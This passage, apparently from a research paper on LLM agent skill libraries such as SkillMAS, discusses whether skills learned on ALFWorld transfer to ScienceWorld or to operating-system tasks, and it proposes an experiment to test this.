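ScienceWorld is also much closer to ALFWorld than a Linux command line is. None of the systems in the two opening tables carried a library from ALFWorld to the operating-system tasks or back. If anything did transfer, it would probably be general habits, such as using exact names and checking the result before finishing, which appear in SkillMAS's skills on both benchmarks. Researchers could test whether such advice transfers by running the same agent on the operating-system tasks with and without its ALFWorld library.
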